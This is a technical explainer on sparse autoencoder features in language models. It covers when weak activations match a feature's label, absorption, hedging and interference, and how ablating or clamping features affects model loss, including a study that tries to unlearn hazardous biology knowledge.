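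The SmolLM2 SAEs use the TopK design, keeping only the 32 largest activations on each token. That probably removes many of the faintest activations that the ReLU encoders in Anthropic's studies keep. The weakest decile of activations in these SAEs may therefore be more specific than the faintest activations of the Golden Gate Bridge feature.

### When the concept is present and the feature is silent

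A feature may fire only on true examples of its concept and still miss most of them. Such a feature has high specificity but low sensitivity, which is the share of passages containing the concept on which the feature fires.

Anthropic researchers tested this on some of the same Claude 3 Sonnet features in a July 2024 update on the Transformer Circuits Thread, the company's interpretability research site. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate 160,000 passages for relevance to each feature's concept. The Golden Gate Bridge appeared in too few passages to test. The other three features usually did not fire, even on highly relevant passages. For example, the tourist attractions feature did not fire on a passage about Cambodia's Angkor Wat temple complex.

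Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, developed a test that works on thousands of features. For each feature, they gave a language model 15 passages that activate it, had the model write ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new passages also activated the feature. They tested features from an SAE with about a million features for Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google. Of the features tested, 1,347 had high interpretability scores. Of these, 82 activated on no more than half of the new passages, and 23 on no more than a fifth.

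Flaws in the new passages do not explain why the feature failed to activate. People who did not know where each passage came from rated 79% of the passages that failed to activate it as indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of other passages that did activate it.

Neither study separates weak activations from strong ones. Both count any activation above zero as a success, and ten of the 15 passages that Tian and colleagues used for each feature were its strongest examples. Their results bear more on the converse conjecture, that a concept extends beyond the feature named after it. But they do show that a name can be wrong in two ways at once, since the tourist attractions feature misses many tourist attractions and also activates weakly on text that is not about them.

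### Features that account for much of the activation

Some features matter more than others because they supply a larger share of the activation on a typical token. Zhang and Wang call this share a feature's dominance. They argue that SAE features should be "atomic interpretable units", meaning, among other things, that each should stand for one concept and no two should stand for the same one. Across more than 600 SAEs, they found that the most dominant features tended to be less interpretable than the rest.

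In the test, a language model writes a description of at most 15 words from the 20 passages that activate the feature most. The model then uses the description to rank three other passages by activation, one each from the high, middle and low parts of the feature's range. Guessing would produce the right order one time in six. The model got it right 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of features and 64.1% of the time for the others.

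The difference was small, and it was not statistically significant for two of the seven SAE designs. But Zhang and Wang found a similar pattern in SAEs trained on artificial data, where they knew the true concepts, so they did not need a language model as judge. In 71 of 105 such SAEs, the dominant features were significantly less closely tied to a single concept.

This matters for ablation because removing a dominant feature generally shifts the activity more, but it does not show that the extra concepts are in the weak activations, since a feature can also respond strongly to several concepts. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (2025), the overlap between the units with the highest average activation for different concepts fell from about 38% in the original model to about 18% in an SAE, so considerable overlap remained among strongly active units.

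The ranking test uses passages from low, middle and high activations, but its score compares one feature with another and does not measure weak activations separately. The low group may even include passages on which the feature does not fire. A feature that fits its name only at high activations could also do well on this test, because the judge will find it easier to rank the low passage last if it has nothing to do with the description.

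## Why would a feature fire weakly on unrelated text?

Templeton and colleagues offered five possible explanations for why their features' names fit weak activations poorly. Activation strength may reflect confidence that the concept is present. A feature may fire strongly on central examples of its concept and weakly on related ideas. The name may be slightly wrong. The SAE may have failed to separate some concepts. Overlapping directions may interfere with one another. Several explanations may apply to the same feature, but they differ in what ablation would remove and whether the loss would count as damage to an unrelated computation.

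A feature may fire weakly because the model has low confidence that its concept is present. For example, if the Golden Gate Bridge feature fires weakly wherever the model gives the bridge a 10% chance of being the subject, nine in ten of those passages will be about something else. Specificity will then be low even if the feature works perfectly. Bricken and colleagues' Arabic feature is consistent with this explanation, since its specificity rises with its activation. If the explanation is right, ablating the feature should make predictions worse where the model's guess was correct and, if anything, slightly better where it was wrong. If ablation mainly harms predictions on text without the concept, low confidence is probably not the explanation.

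If weak activations mark related ideas, or the feature's name is slightly wrong, ablation removes part of how the model represents a related subject. As with the nuclear weapons feature that Kerrigan and colleagues describe, this would do real damage, but the affected abilities would either be close to the named concept or seem unrelated only because of the name.

If the SAE had mixed a second, unrelated concept into the feature, the loss would clearly count as damage to an unrelated computation. But that would be a flaw in the SAE, and another SAE for the same model might keep the two concepts apart. Interference is harder to classify, because removing the activation can do harm even though the activation has no function of its own.

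### What ablation removes when directions overlap

Suppose a concept with unit direction c has no feature of its own. Feature 1 stands for something else, but its direction overlaps with c, so that c·d_1 = 0.3. On a token where only the concept without a feature is present, at strength 10, the activity is x = 10c. If the encoder weights equal d_1 and we ignore the biases, feature 1 fires at 10 × 0.3 = 3. Ablating it gives

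x′ = 10c − 3d_1

Ablating feature 1 reduces the signal along c to 10 − 3 × 0.3 = 9.1, which removes 9% of an unrelated concept. The share removed is the square of the cosine, so it falls quickly as the overlap shrinks.

Of the 3 units that ablation subtracts, 0.9 lie along c and about 2.86 lie at right angles to it (the two combine by Pythagoras). The larger part pushes the vector away from d_1. A later layer that responds to d_1 now receives 0 instead of a false signal of 3, which may be an improvement. But if a third concept's direction is at right angles to c and has a cosine of 0.5 with d_1, the signal along that direction changes from 0 to −1.5. Ablation can therefore do harm even when the encoder activated the feature by mistake.

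The activation is a mistake only when judged by the feature's meaning. If feature 1 were inactive, the squared reconstruction error would be 100. Firing at 3 reduces the error to 91 and adds a sparsity penalty of 3λ, so it lowers the SAE's training loss whenever λ is below 3.

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) gives an idea of how large such overlaps may be. It uses artificial data built from 16,384 known concepts in 768 dimensions. The absolute cosine between a concept and its closest neighbour averaged about 0.15. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion concepts would produce a similar overlap in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B. With a cosine of 0.15, feature 1 would fire at 1.5, and ablating it would remove a little over 2% of the signal along c. The concept directions in the artificial data were random apart from a step that spread them out, so related concepts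 in a real model may overlap more.

Interference should produce weak activations rather than strong ones. If both concepts usually have a strength of 10, feature 1 fires at 10 on its own concept and at only 3 on the other. A suitable offset or threshold would remove the false activation, but it would also stop the feature from firing on faint examples of its own concept.

None of the SAE designs in the benchmark recovered the concepts perfectly, even though the data satisfied the SAE assumption that activity is a sum of concept directions. One design, Matching Pursuit, picks features one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before picking the next. It reconstructed the data better by exploiting the overlaps, without learning the true concepts.

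### Feature absorption

SAE training can also mix concepts whose directions don't overlap. *A is for Absorption* demonstrates this in a toy model with four concepts at right angles. When the concepts occur independently, an SAE with four features recovers each of them. But when one concept occurs only alongside a more general one, as the word "short" always comes with the property "starts with S", the general concept's feature stops firing whenever the specific concept is present. The direction of the specific concept's feature includes both concepts.

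A short proof shows why. Let u be the direction of the general concept and v that of the specific one. Give the general feature the encoder weights u − δv and the specific feature the direction v + δu, where δ runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). When both concepts are present, x = u + v. The general feature fires at 1 − δ and the specific feature at 1, so the reconstruction is

(1 − δ)u + (v + δu) = u + v

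This reconstruction is exact for every δ, but the total activation is 2 − δ, so the sparsity penalty is lowest at full absorption. The proof does not scale the specific feature's direction to length 1. If we do, the total falls from 2 to about 1.41 instead of to 1, but the penalty is still lowest at full absorption.

The researchers found a real case in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B. One feature fires on most tokens that start with S, but not on "short", where a feature for that word fires instead. When they asked the model for the word's first letter, ablating the "short" feature had a far larger effect than ablating any other feature. The effect largely disappeared when they first removed the "starts with S" component from the feature's direction. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in SAEs with more features or with fewer features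 active at once.

Ablating the "short" feature therefore harms spelling, a different ability from understanding what the word means. This resembles the harm the LessWrong commenter predicted, but it comes from the feature firing strongly on the word it is named after. So absorption doesn't explain why a feature would fire weakly on unrelated text.

Absorption can produce weak activations on text where the concept is present. In another version of the toy model, the strength of the general concept varied. The general feature fired at 1.00 when its concept was alone, but at only 0.22 when the specific concept was there too, although the general concept was just as strong. The specific feature was supplying most of the general concept, and the weak activation supplied the rest. The measure of absorption in real SAEs counts only cases where the general feature does not fire at all, so it leaves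 out this partial form.

### Feature hedging

Absorption occurs when the SAE has a feature for each concept. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, studied what happens when it has too few. They trained an SAE with a single feature on two concepts whose directions were at right angles. When the concepts occurred independently, the feature matched the more common one exactly. But when the second concept occurred only with the first, in a fifth of the first's occurrences, the feature's encoder weights and direction both contained about a quarter as much of the second concept as of the first.

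A feature can mix two concepts, which is called hedging, because reconstructing both imperfectly gives a lower squared error than reconstructing one and ignoring the other. A stronger sparsity penalty does not prevent hedging when the second concept appears only with the first, because including it does not make the feature fire more often.

The result was different when the second concept could also occur without the first. It appeared in 10% of inputs without the first concept and 20% of inputs with it. The feature still mixed the two concepts under a weak sparsity penalty, but matched the first under a strong one. A mixed feature can fire weakly on unrelated text when the second concept occurs alone. For example, a feature with a quarter as much of the second concept as the first would fire at about 0.97 on the first concept alone and 0.24 on the second alone, if each had a strength of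 1 and we ignore the biases.

The arithmetic of ablation is the same as for overlapping directions. When only the second concept is present, ablation removes about 6% of it and pushes the vector away from the first concept. When only the first is present, ablation also subtracts some of the absent second concept. The mixing therefore affects ablation at every activation strength, even though the off-concept activations are weak.

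Chanin and colleagues looked for hedging in real SAEs by adding 64 features to a trained SAE and continuing training. If an old feature's direction had included part of a concept that now had its own feature, the further training should remove that part. They compared this change with the change along random directions and with the change in an SAE trained further without new features. For Gemma 2 2B, hedging was much worse in SAEs with 4,096 features or fewer, but it was still present in the largest SAE, which had 65,536.

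In a separate test they added just one feature, which came to fire on links to style sheets in web pages. The old feature that lost the most along the new feature's direction was one for "rel", an HTML attribute that often appears in such links. The two concepts are closely related, so most of the extra damage from ablating the old feature would probably have been on text related to its label. The measure also tracks directions, not activations, so it does not show how often hedging made a feature fire weakly.

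### The wrong number of active features

An SAE can have a feature for every concept and still mix them if too few features can fire at once. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) used a toy model with five concepts, with two present on average. An SAE with an average of two active features learned all five correctly. When they limited the average to 1.8 and started training from the correct solution, the SAE moved away from it. One concept tended to occur with each of the other four, and part of it ended up in all four of their features.

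One experiment compared SAEs with 5, 11 and 18 active features on data containing 50 concepts, with an average of 11 present at once. The SAE with 11 active features recovered the concepts. With 18, many features were still correct, but with 5, every feature mixed concepts together. Yet these mixed features reconstructed the data better than the correct features did under the same limit of 5, with a squared error of 2.73 against 4.88. So better reconstruction at a given sparsity is not evidence of cleaner features.

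A feature may also contain a negative amount of another concept if the two rarely occur together. The researchers imagine a feature for French poetry with a negative component of Harry Potter. This feature would not fire on Harry Potter alone, but ablating its strong activation on a French poem would do damage by adding a little Harry Potter to the model's activity.

In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, SAEs seemed to work best with about 200 active features per token. Features made the best classifiers around that number, and below it their directions began to line up more with arbitrary activity vectors, which suggests mixing. Many public SAEs have fewer than 100 active features per token. Some of the evidence on weak activations in the last section comes from SAEs with 32 or even eight, although those were for smaller models.

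However, allowing more features to fire may not raise specificity. *A is for Absorption* tested first-letter features in Google's public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. In SAEs with few active features per token, these features were usually right when they fired but missed many examples. As the number of active features rose, they missed fewer examples but fired more often on the wrong letters. An SAE with more active features could therefore have cleaner directions but also more off-concept activations.

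### Is some mixing unavoidable?

Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, treat mixing as a consequence of compression. The rate is the average number of active features, and the distortion is the average squared error. They measure polysemanticity by finding the true concept closest to each feature's direction:

P = average over features of (1 − cos²)

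where the cosine is between the feature and that concept. P is zero if every feature points along a single concept.

Their first theorem is that, for a given distortion, a stricter limit on P never reduces the number of active features needed and may increase it. This follows almost directly from the definitions, because a stricter limit leaves fewer SAEs to choose from. The theorem doesn't give the size of any increase.

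The second theorem covers a simplified setting, where concepts lie at right angles and are either present at strength 1 or absent. In an SAE that doesn't mix concepts, each concept present requires one active feature, or adds one unit of squared error if it is left out. The average number of active features (rate) and the average squared error (distortion) therefore add up to at least the average number of concepts present. Suppose that number is 3, and a mixed SAE achieves a distortion of 0.5 with two active features. An unmixed SAE would need at least 2.5 active features on average to match that distortion.

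An SAE can sometimes lower its error by combining two concepts in one feature. If it has only two features for three concepts, i, j and k, it could represent j and k and leave out i, or it could combine i and j in one feature and use the other for k. Combining them gives a lower error if i and j occur together more often than j occurs without i.

Whether combining two concepts gives less error than leaving one out depends on how often they occur together, not on whether they are correlated. If each concept is independently present on 60% of tokens, leaving one out gives an error of 0.6, while combining the two gives only 0.48. Few concepts in language are that common, though. Combining two rare concepts gives less error than leaving either one out only if they usually occur together.

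To make the problem manageable, the theory assumes that each concept enters a feature either fully or not at all. This matters for weak activations. The table shows how strongly different features would fire on two concepts at right angles, each with a strength of 1, if their encoder weights had length 1 and there were no biases:

| What the feature contains | Concept 1 alone | Concept 2 alone | Both |
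|---|---|---|---|
| Concept 1 only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Concept 1 plus a quarter as much of concept 2 | 0.97 | 0.24 | 1.21 |
| Concept 1 minus a quarter as much of concept 2 | 0.97 | 0 | 0.73 |
| Equal amounts of both | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.41 |

A feature that mixes two concepts equally fires as strongly on one as on the other. The tradeoff theory therefore explains why a feature might be polysemantic at every strength, but not why it would match its label only at high activations. Hedging does predict that pattern when the feature includes a small share of a second concept.

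Mencattini and colleagues also used the theory to check nine existing measures of SAE quality, reasoning that a good measure of mixing should show the tradeoff. None clearly did. Scores based on descriptions written by language models did worst, ranking 89% of the relevant pairs of TopK SAEs for Gemma in the wrong order. But the theorem is about the best SAE possible within given limits, and two trained SAEs may fall short of the best by different amounts, so the result is a reason to be cautious about those scores but doesn't prove that they fail to detect mixing.

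### Features that share a code

A weak activation may also be meaningful only in combination with other features. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom looked for groups of features that often fire on the same token in GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B. One group in Gemma fires on "of" in phrases about amounts, and includes a feature for "some of" and another for "all of". The phrase tends to be something like "many of" when the "some of" feature is the stronger of the two, and more like "almost all of" when it is the weaker.

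In "almost all of", the lower activation of the "some of" feature helps distinguish "almost all" from "all". If later layers use that difference, ablating the feature would reduce it. This explanation comes closest to the commenter's claim, because the lower activation carries information that the strong one alone would not. However, the computation is still about quantities, which is close to what the feature's name describes.

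Another group of features in Gemma fires on the words for the numbers from two to ten, and the activation strength of two of these features tracks the size of the number. A low activation of either one indicates a different number rather than a less clear presence of the concept.

Other groups of features fit the idea that activations reflect confidence. In GPT-2 small, different features fire on "how" in a question, as in "How did you guys meet?", and on "how" expressing degree, as in "how difficult this issue is". On a phrase such as "how I train you", which could be part of a question or a statement, those two features share most of the activation, while others in the group fire weakly. Clarke and colleagues suggest that this pattern may represent uncertainty about the meaning.

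Examining a feature alone can miss its role in a group of features. One feature in GPT-2 small looks like a Tuesday feature because it fires mostly on "Tuesday". But it also fires alongside the features for other days when there is no space before the word. It seems to help distinguish "Friday" from " Friday", which the model treats as different tokens. Ablating it could therefore affect how the model handles every day of the week. The activations responsible need not be weak, since on tokens without the space it fires about as strongly as the feature for the day itself.

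The researchers found these examples by searching the groups by hand. The examples show which features fire together, but they don't show how the model behaves when one of those features is removed. In GPT-2 small, the researchers also ignored activations below 1.5 to reduce noise, so the weakest activations were left out. The groups became smaller and rarer as the number of features in the SAE grew, so shared codes may matter less in very large SAEs.

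Features do not always simply add up when words are combined. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) compared the features active on a noun with and without adjectives, as in "shovel" and "yellow shovel". Adding one to five adjectives typically switched off 20% to 60% of the features that had been active on the noun. If features simply added up, those features would have stayed active and the adjectives would only have brought in new ones. The researchers worked mainly with Gemma 3 270M, a small open model, but found similar trends in models with up to 27 billion parameters.

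Bolik and colleagues thought interference alone was too weak to explain the size of the effect. Absorption didn't seem sufficient either, because SAEs designed to reduce it showed a similar pattern. Among the lost features that had been active in earlier layers, about 80% had encoder values on the noun that were close to zero rather than strongly negative. But they counted features only as on or off, so we don't know whether the lost ones had been firing weakly. Their result does mean that ablating a feature can subtract something from "shovel" but nothing from "yellow shovel".

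## Does the model use a feature's weak activations?

Whether the model uses a feature's weak activations depends on how the loss responds to a small shift along the feature direction. We can't infer this from the cause of the activations, because those caused by interference may still change what later layers compute, and those that mark a faint but real concept may have no effect on the output.

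### How much one activation can matter

The approximation given earlier, which multiplies the activation by the slope of the loss, is accurate only for small shifts. A second term makes it more accurate for larger ones. If feature i fires at f_i on a token, ablating it there changes the loss by about

ΔL ≈ −f_i(∇L·d_i) + ½f_i²(d_iᵀHd_i)

The gradient ∇L is how fast the loss changes with each number in the activity vector, so ∇L·d_i is the slope of the loss along the feature direction. H is the matrix of second derivatives, and d_iᵀHd_i is the curvature, or how quickly that slope changes as the vector moves in that direction.

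The first term is the earlier approximation, and the second corrects for the change in slope as the vector moves. When the curvature is positive, the second term raises the loss whichever way the vector moves, and it grows with the square of the activation.

For the feature that fires at 8 in a travel article and at 0.4 in a recipe, suppose the slope is −0.01 and the curvature is 0.01 in both places. The slope term is larger in the recipe (0.004 versus 0.0008), while the curvature term is larger in the travel article (0.32 versus 0.08). Removing the strong activation does about 83 times as much damage as removing the weak one, though it is only 20 times as large.

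### Many weak activations against a few strong ones

Weak activations can make up in number for what they lack in size. Suppose that 90% of a feature's firings have strength 1 and the other 10% have strength 10, with the same slope and curvature everywhere. The share of the damage that comes from the weak firings then depends on which term dominates:

| Firings | Strength | Share under linear weighting | Share under quadratic weighting |
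|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 1 | 47% | 8% |
| 10 | 10 | 53% | 92% |

Linear weighting sums the activations (90 against 100), while quadratic weighting sums their squares (90 against 1,000). The difference is greater in the earlier example of fifty firings at 0.4 for each one at 8, where the weak firings' share is 71% under linear weighting and 11% under quadratic weighting.

Linear effects can also cancel. With a slope of −0.01 everywhere, removing the 90 weak activations in the table would raise the total loss by 0.9, and removing the ten strong ones would raise it by 1.0. But if 40 of the weak activations each hurt the model's predictions as much as each of the other 50 helped, removing all 90 would raise the loss by only 0.1, which is 9% of the increase from removing all 100 activations.

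There is reason to expect this kind of cancellation on ordinary text. Suppose a model gives a token a 50% chance of coming next, and each unit of a feature's activation adds 1 to that token's logit, the score from which the model computes its probability. Removing an activation of 0.1 raises the loss by 0.0512 if that token comes next and lowers it by 0.0488 if another token does. When the model's 50% predictions come true half the time, the loss rises by only 0.00125 on average. Removing an activation of 1 raises the average loss by 0.120, about 96 times as much for ten times the activation.

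The same holds for models of any depth. If a model's probabilities match the true frequencies on the text where a feature fires, the average rise in loss equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its predictions before and after the ablation. For small shifts, this divergence grows with the square of the activation. So on text like the model's training data, weighting activations by their square is probably the better first guess.

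The linear effects may not cancel where the model's probabilities are very inaccurate, which may happen on unusual text or after further training as a chatbot. They also cancel only on average, so they may all point the same way on a single exam question or a set of related questions.

### Ablation at two activation levels

Bricken and colleagues ablated their Arabic script feature on passages from two parts of its activation range. In the weaker group, the feature fired about half as strongly on the middle token as in the stronger group. Ablation made the Arabic text harder to predict in both groups, especially where the feature was more active.

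The model therefore uses activations well below the top of the feature's range. But half of a strong activation is not very weak, and the predictions that got worse were of Arabic script. The comparison provides little evidence about whether the model uses the weakest activations, most of which occur on other text.

Their DNA feature also fires on the punctuation just before a DNA sequence, and ablating it makes the sequence harder to predict. The model uses the feature's activation on text without DNA letters, but still to predict DNA.

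Bricken and colleagues argue that strong activations matter more, so interpreting them correctly is more important. The argument is strong for their one-layer transformer. After the layer their SAE describes, the model applies only linear steps and a normalisation that rescales the vector before producing the logits. If we ignore the rescaling, doubling an activation doubles its effect on every logit.

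Later layers in a deeper model can respond in more complicated ways. Bricken and colleagues say their argument for this case relies on conjectures and heuristics, such as the existence of many linear paths through a network, and is not "watertight". They note that it must hold for small enough activations, because a smooth function is close to a straight line over a short enough distance. This does not show that a strong activation always has more effect than a weak one.

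In attention, the effect of a weak activation relative to a strong one can depend on how much attention a token already receives. An attention head gives each earlier token a score and converts the scores into shares of its attention. Suppose a strong activation adds 5 to one token's score and a weak one, a tenth as large, adds 0.5. If the token starts with 1% of the attention, the strong activation raises its share to 60% and the weak one raises it to 1.6%, which is about a hundredth of the increase. If the token starts with 50%, the strong activation raises its share to 99% and the weak one raises it to 62%, about a quarter of the increase.

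### What the weights show

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, looked for each feature's roles in the model's weights instead of in the text that activates it. They multiplied each feature direction by the matrix that turns the residual stream into logits to see which tokens the feature makes more likely. They also multiplied it by the weights of the next layer's attention heads to see whether the feature affects which tokens a token attends to, or how much attention it receives from others.

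By the researchers' criteria, about a quarter of the features in Gemma 2 2B and 9B promoted a coherent set of tokens, such as different forms of the word "trust". This share depends on cutoffs that they chose after inspecting features at several settings. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share was near zero in the early layers and over 50% in the last layer.

Liu and Deng then used ablation to test the roles they had inferred from the weights. Removing a feature that promoted a coherent set of tokens changed the logit of its top token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the model and layer. The median change was 0.02 to 0.13 for features of similar size that fired at the same position but did not promote a coherent set. Removing features with a predicted role in attention also affected the relevant attention heads much more than removing comparable features did.

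These results matter for weak activations because later layers apply the same weights however strongly a feature fires. A feature that directs attention at full strength pushes it the same way at a tenth of that strength, though perhaps too weakly to matter. A name based on text may leave out this role. In the two Gemma models, features that did not promote a coherent set of tokens tended to have a larger potential role in attention.

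But Liu and Deng ran each ablation on the prompt that activated the feature most. They showed that features play their predicted roles when they are most active, but left open whether weak activations play the same roles to any useful extent.

### When the model's sensitivity varies

The weightings in the table assume that the slope is the same wherever the feature fires. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, show how much can depend on this assumption. With f_t for the activation at position t in a prompt and g_t for the slope there, the average linear effect of ablation over a set of prompts is

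E[ΔL] ≈ −Σ_t E[f_t]E[g_t] − Σ_t cov(f_t, g_t)

The first sum is the effect we would predict from the feature's average activation and the model's average sensitivity to it. The second is a covariance, which measures whether activation and slope rise and fall together across prompts. Guo and colleagues use the log-probability of the correct answer instead of the loss, which reverses the signs but does not affect the split.

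The covariance can greatly change how much the weak activations matter. In the earlier example, a slope of −0.01 everywhere gave the weak activations 47% of the linear effect. Their share would fall to 15% if the slope were −0.002 at the weak activations only, and rise to 82% if it were −0.002 at the strong activations only.

Guo and colleagues estimated both terms for features in four models, on tasks such as naming a country's capital, completing a pattern and adding numbers. They had chosen the features for their statistical association with the model's performance on each task. The table shows how often the covariance term was the larger of the two, and how often adding it reversed the sign of the predicted effect:

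| Model | Covariance term larger | Sign reversed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 52% | 26% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 34% | 17% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39% | 18% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17% | 4% |

Guo and colleagues explain the large covariances by how rarely features fire. At a single position, the size of the covariance term relative to the other term is

|corr(f, g)| × CV(f) × CV(g)

where CV, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation divided by the absolute value of the mean. A feature that fires at a fixed strength on 10% of prompts has a CV of 3. If the slope has a CV of 1, a correlation of just over a third is enough to make the covariance term the larger one.

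This example shows that the result is not direct evidence about weak activations, since the feature has none and its covariance comes entirely from the difference between firing and not firing. The estimates are also noisy, because each group contained at most eleven comparable prompts. Guo and colleagues could distinguish the covariance from zero in only 115 of 743 cases. When they selected features differently, and required them to fire on the last token of at least 10% of prompts, the covariance term was the larger term for only 3% to 4% of features in the Gemma models.

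The result means that we can't estimate the damage from ablating a feature using only the share of its total activation that falls on unrelated text. That share shows where ablation makes changes, but even for small shifts, the damage also depends on the slopes.

Guo and colleagues also ablated one feature at a time and compared the results with the linear predictions. When ablation caused a change, they predicted its direction correctly in 91% to 97% of cases using the slope for each prompt. The correlation between the predicted and actual changes was above 0.9 for GPT-2 and Llama but only about 0.6 for the two Gemma models, so the linear term left out much of the effect in Gemma. These tests used prompts with a known correct answer, where the cancellation expected on ordinary text may not occur.

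In one of their examples, a larger edit had a smaller effect. Gemma 2 9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 34.9% as the next word after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the feature with the strongest statistical association with the answer barely changed this probability. Ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 40.3%, although that edit was only about a quarter as large. The researchers chose this example as an illustration, so it does not show how common such cases are. It also compares two features rather than two activations of the same feature, but it does show that a larger activation is not necessarily more important.

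### Rounding small activations to zero

Templeton and colleagues found that rounding small activations to zero improved specificity without adding much reconstruction error. But the small increase in error does not rule out that later layers need those activations.

Reconstruction error counts every direction equally, whether later layers depend on it or ignore it. It also changes little when a weak activation is removed. Templeton and colleagues scaled the model's activity so that its average squared length equalled the number of dimensions, and their SAEs explained at least 65% of its variance. With this scaling, an SAE that left 35% unexplained in a model with 768 dimensions would have a squared error of roughly 269. Zeroing an activation of 1 would add about 1 to this, or 0.4%, if the existing error were unrelated to the feature's direction.

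Measuring the loss is more informative. As described earlier, *Improving SAE’s by Sqrt()-ing L1 & Removing Lowest Activating Features* showed that removing small activations raises the loss of Pythia-70M. The post also compared four ways of choosing which activations to remove, and a single threshold for all features worked better than a separate threshold for each. This suggests that an activation's absolute size predicts its importance better than its size relative to the feature's other activations. An activation that is weak for a feature that usually fires very strongly may matter more than one that is strong for a feature that never fires far above zero.

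The effect of ablating one feature is hard to infer from the rise in loss of about 0.08 per token. The quadratic term applies to the combined shift, so removing many weak activations on the same token can do more damage than the sum of their separate effects. Suppose that removing any one of 30 weak activations raises the average loss by 0.0001 through the quadratic term alone. Removing all 30 raises it by 0.003 if their effects on the model's predictions are unrelated, but by 0.09 if they all push the predictions the same way.

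The same post suggests that some small activations come from how the SAE was trained. Replacing each activation in the sparsity penalty with its square root penalises small activations more and large ones less. For SAEs with more than about 15 active features per token, this gave a lower loss for the same number of active features. In the examples given, the median activation rose from 0.28 to 0.43. So some weak activations may carry information that the model needs but that an SAE could represent with fewer features.

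The LessWrong commenter cited no experiment to support the claim that removing small activations raises the loss less than removing large ones. The closest match is the Pythia-70M post, which measured the effect of removing small activations but reported no comparable removal of large ones. The claim is plausible and fits Bricken and colleagues' results for the Arabic feature, but neither the post nor those results test it across many features.

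In another LessWrong discussion of Anthropic's work, Joseph Bloom, an SAE researcher, said a thorough study of removing weakly active features after training could help. He thought the true number of active features might be very high, or the weakest ones might contribute too little to the reconstruction to matter in practice. The mixing that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso later found in SAEs with too few active features is a reason not to discard weak features just to make an SAE sparser. But their experiments varied the number of active features during training, so they do not show what a model loses when someone removes weak activations from a trained SAE.

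## How much ability is lost when features are ablated?

Zeroing a single well-chosen feature usually has little effect on a model's performance on unrelated text. Zeroing hundreds at once, or pushing one feature far outside its normal range, can reduce accuracy on other tasks by a quarter or more. Most of this evidence comes from researchers with a practical aim, such as removing dangerous knowledge, who measured other abilities to check for side effects. Their results show how much ability a model loses, but seldom whether weak activations explain the loss.

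### Biology knowledge in two Gemma models

Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, tried to make the chat versions of Gemma 2B and its successor, Gemma 2 2B, forget biology that could help someone build a weapon. They tested forgetting with the 1,273 multiple-choice biology questions in the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. They kept only the questions that a model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the four options, which left 172 for Gemma 2B. This filter was imperfect, because the model got 39 of the 172 right in every order without seeing the question. To measure side effects, they used MMLU questions on US history, geography, computer science and human aging, and the loss on 50,000 tokens of web text.

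They first studied one feature in Gemma 2B, from an SAE with about 16,000 features that they had trained on the residual stream at layer 9. Feature 9163 fires on text about natural selection, mutation and adaptation. They took a question about antibiotic resistance in bats and set the feature to different values wherever it fired:

| Value of the feature | Effect on the model's answer |
|---|---|
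| 0 (ablation) | The correct option keeps a probability above 99% |
| −5 | Very little change |
| −10 to −15 | The correct option starts to lose probability |
| −18 to −20 | A wrong option has a probability above 99% |

Ablation had no noticeable effect. Only a large negative value removed the knowledge, and its side effects were small. The loss on web text had barely risen at −20, and accuracy on the unrelated MMLU questions had not fallen even at −30.

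This result also suggests that the model did not rely heavily on the feature's weak activations. The feature reached 10.88 on the biology questions but never exceeded 2.6 on a sample of 176,000 tokens of web text, so all its activations there were in the bottom quarter of its range. Ablation would move the vector at those tokens by at most 2.6 units, while clamping to −20 moves it by more than 20. If the model had relied heavily on these activations, the larger change should have noticeably raised the loss on web text. However, an average over 50,000 tokens could hide damage to a few of them, and much of the text that activated the feature was about related subjects, such as survival and adaptation.

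Farrell and colleagues repeated the experiment with randomly chosen features that were active on the same question. Some had no effect on the answer, and others changed it but had large side effects. Only features related to biology removed the knowledge with few side effects.

### When ablation fails to remove its target

Because ablation failed on the bat question, we can infer less from its lack of side effects. The model may have recovered the information it needed from other features or from the error term. If so, the same redundancy could protect unrelated tasks that normally use the feature's weak activations. The experiment would then show that the model can do those tasks without the feature, but not that it normally makes no use of it. An ablation that did work on the bat question could still have side effects.

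The result still bears on the LessWrong commenter's claim, because ablating this feature did not make the model noticeably less capable. The limitation matters more for removing knowledge, which will require a stronger edit or more features. Either may do damage that ablating one feature does not.

Farrell and colleagues tried both. In Gemma 2 2B, they clamped 10, 20 or 50 features to negative values at once. The features came from one of Google's public SAEs for layer 3, which has about 16,000 features, with an average of 59 active per token. The researchers discarded features that fired too often on Wikipedia text (for example, on more than 1% of tokens), then chose the remaining ones that fired most often on text related to bioweapons.

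Clamping 10 to 20 features removed a significant share of the hazardous knowledge. But for the same amount of forgetting, it lowered accuracy on unrelated MMLU questions more than Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) did. RMU is an existing method that fine-tunes a model to distort its activity on hazardous text while preserving it on ordinary text. On web text, however, clamping seemed to add less loss than RMU. Clamping 10 features added less loss than clamping 20 or 50, but the number of features made no clear difference to the MMLU scores.

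The selection rule biases these results towards features that are safe to ablate, because it excludes features that fire often on ordinary text, whose off-concept activations would be most likely to matter. For Gemma 2B, the researchers also tried choosing features by their estimated effect on the answers. They found that 3% to 5% of these features often greatly increased the loss without helping the model forget, and recommended checking for them. A typical feature may therefore be fairly safe to edit, while a small minority causes most of the damage.

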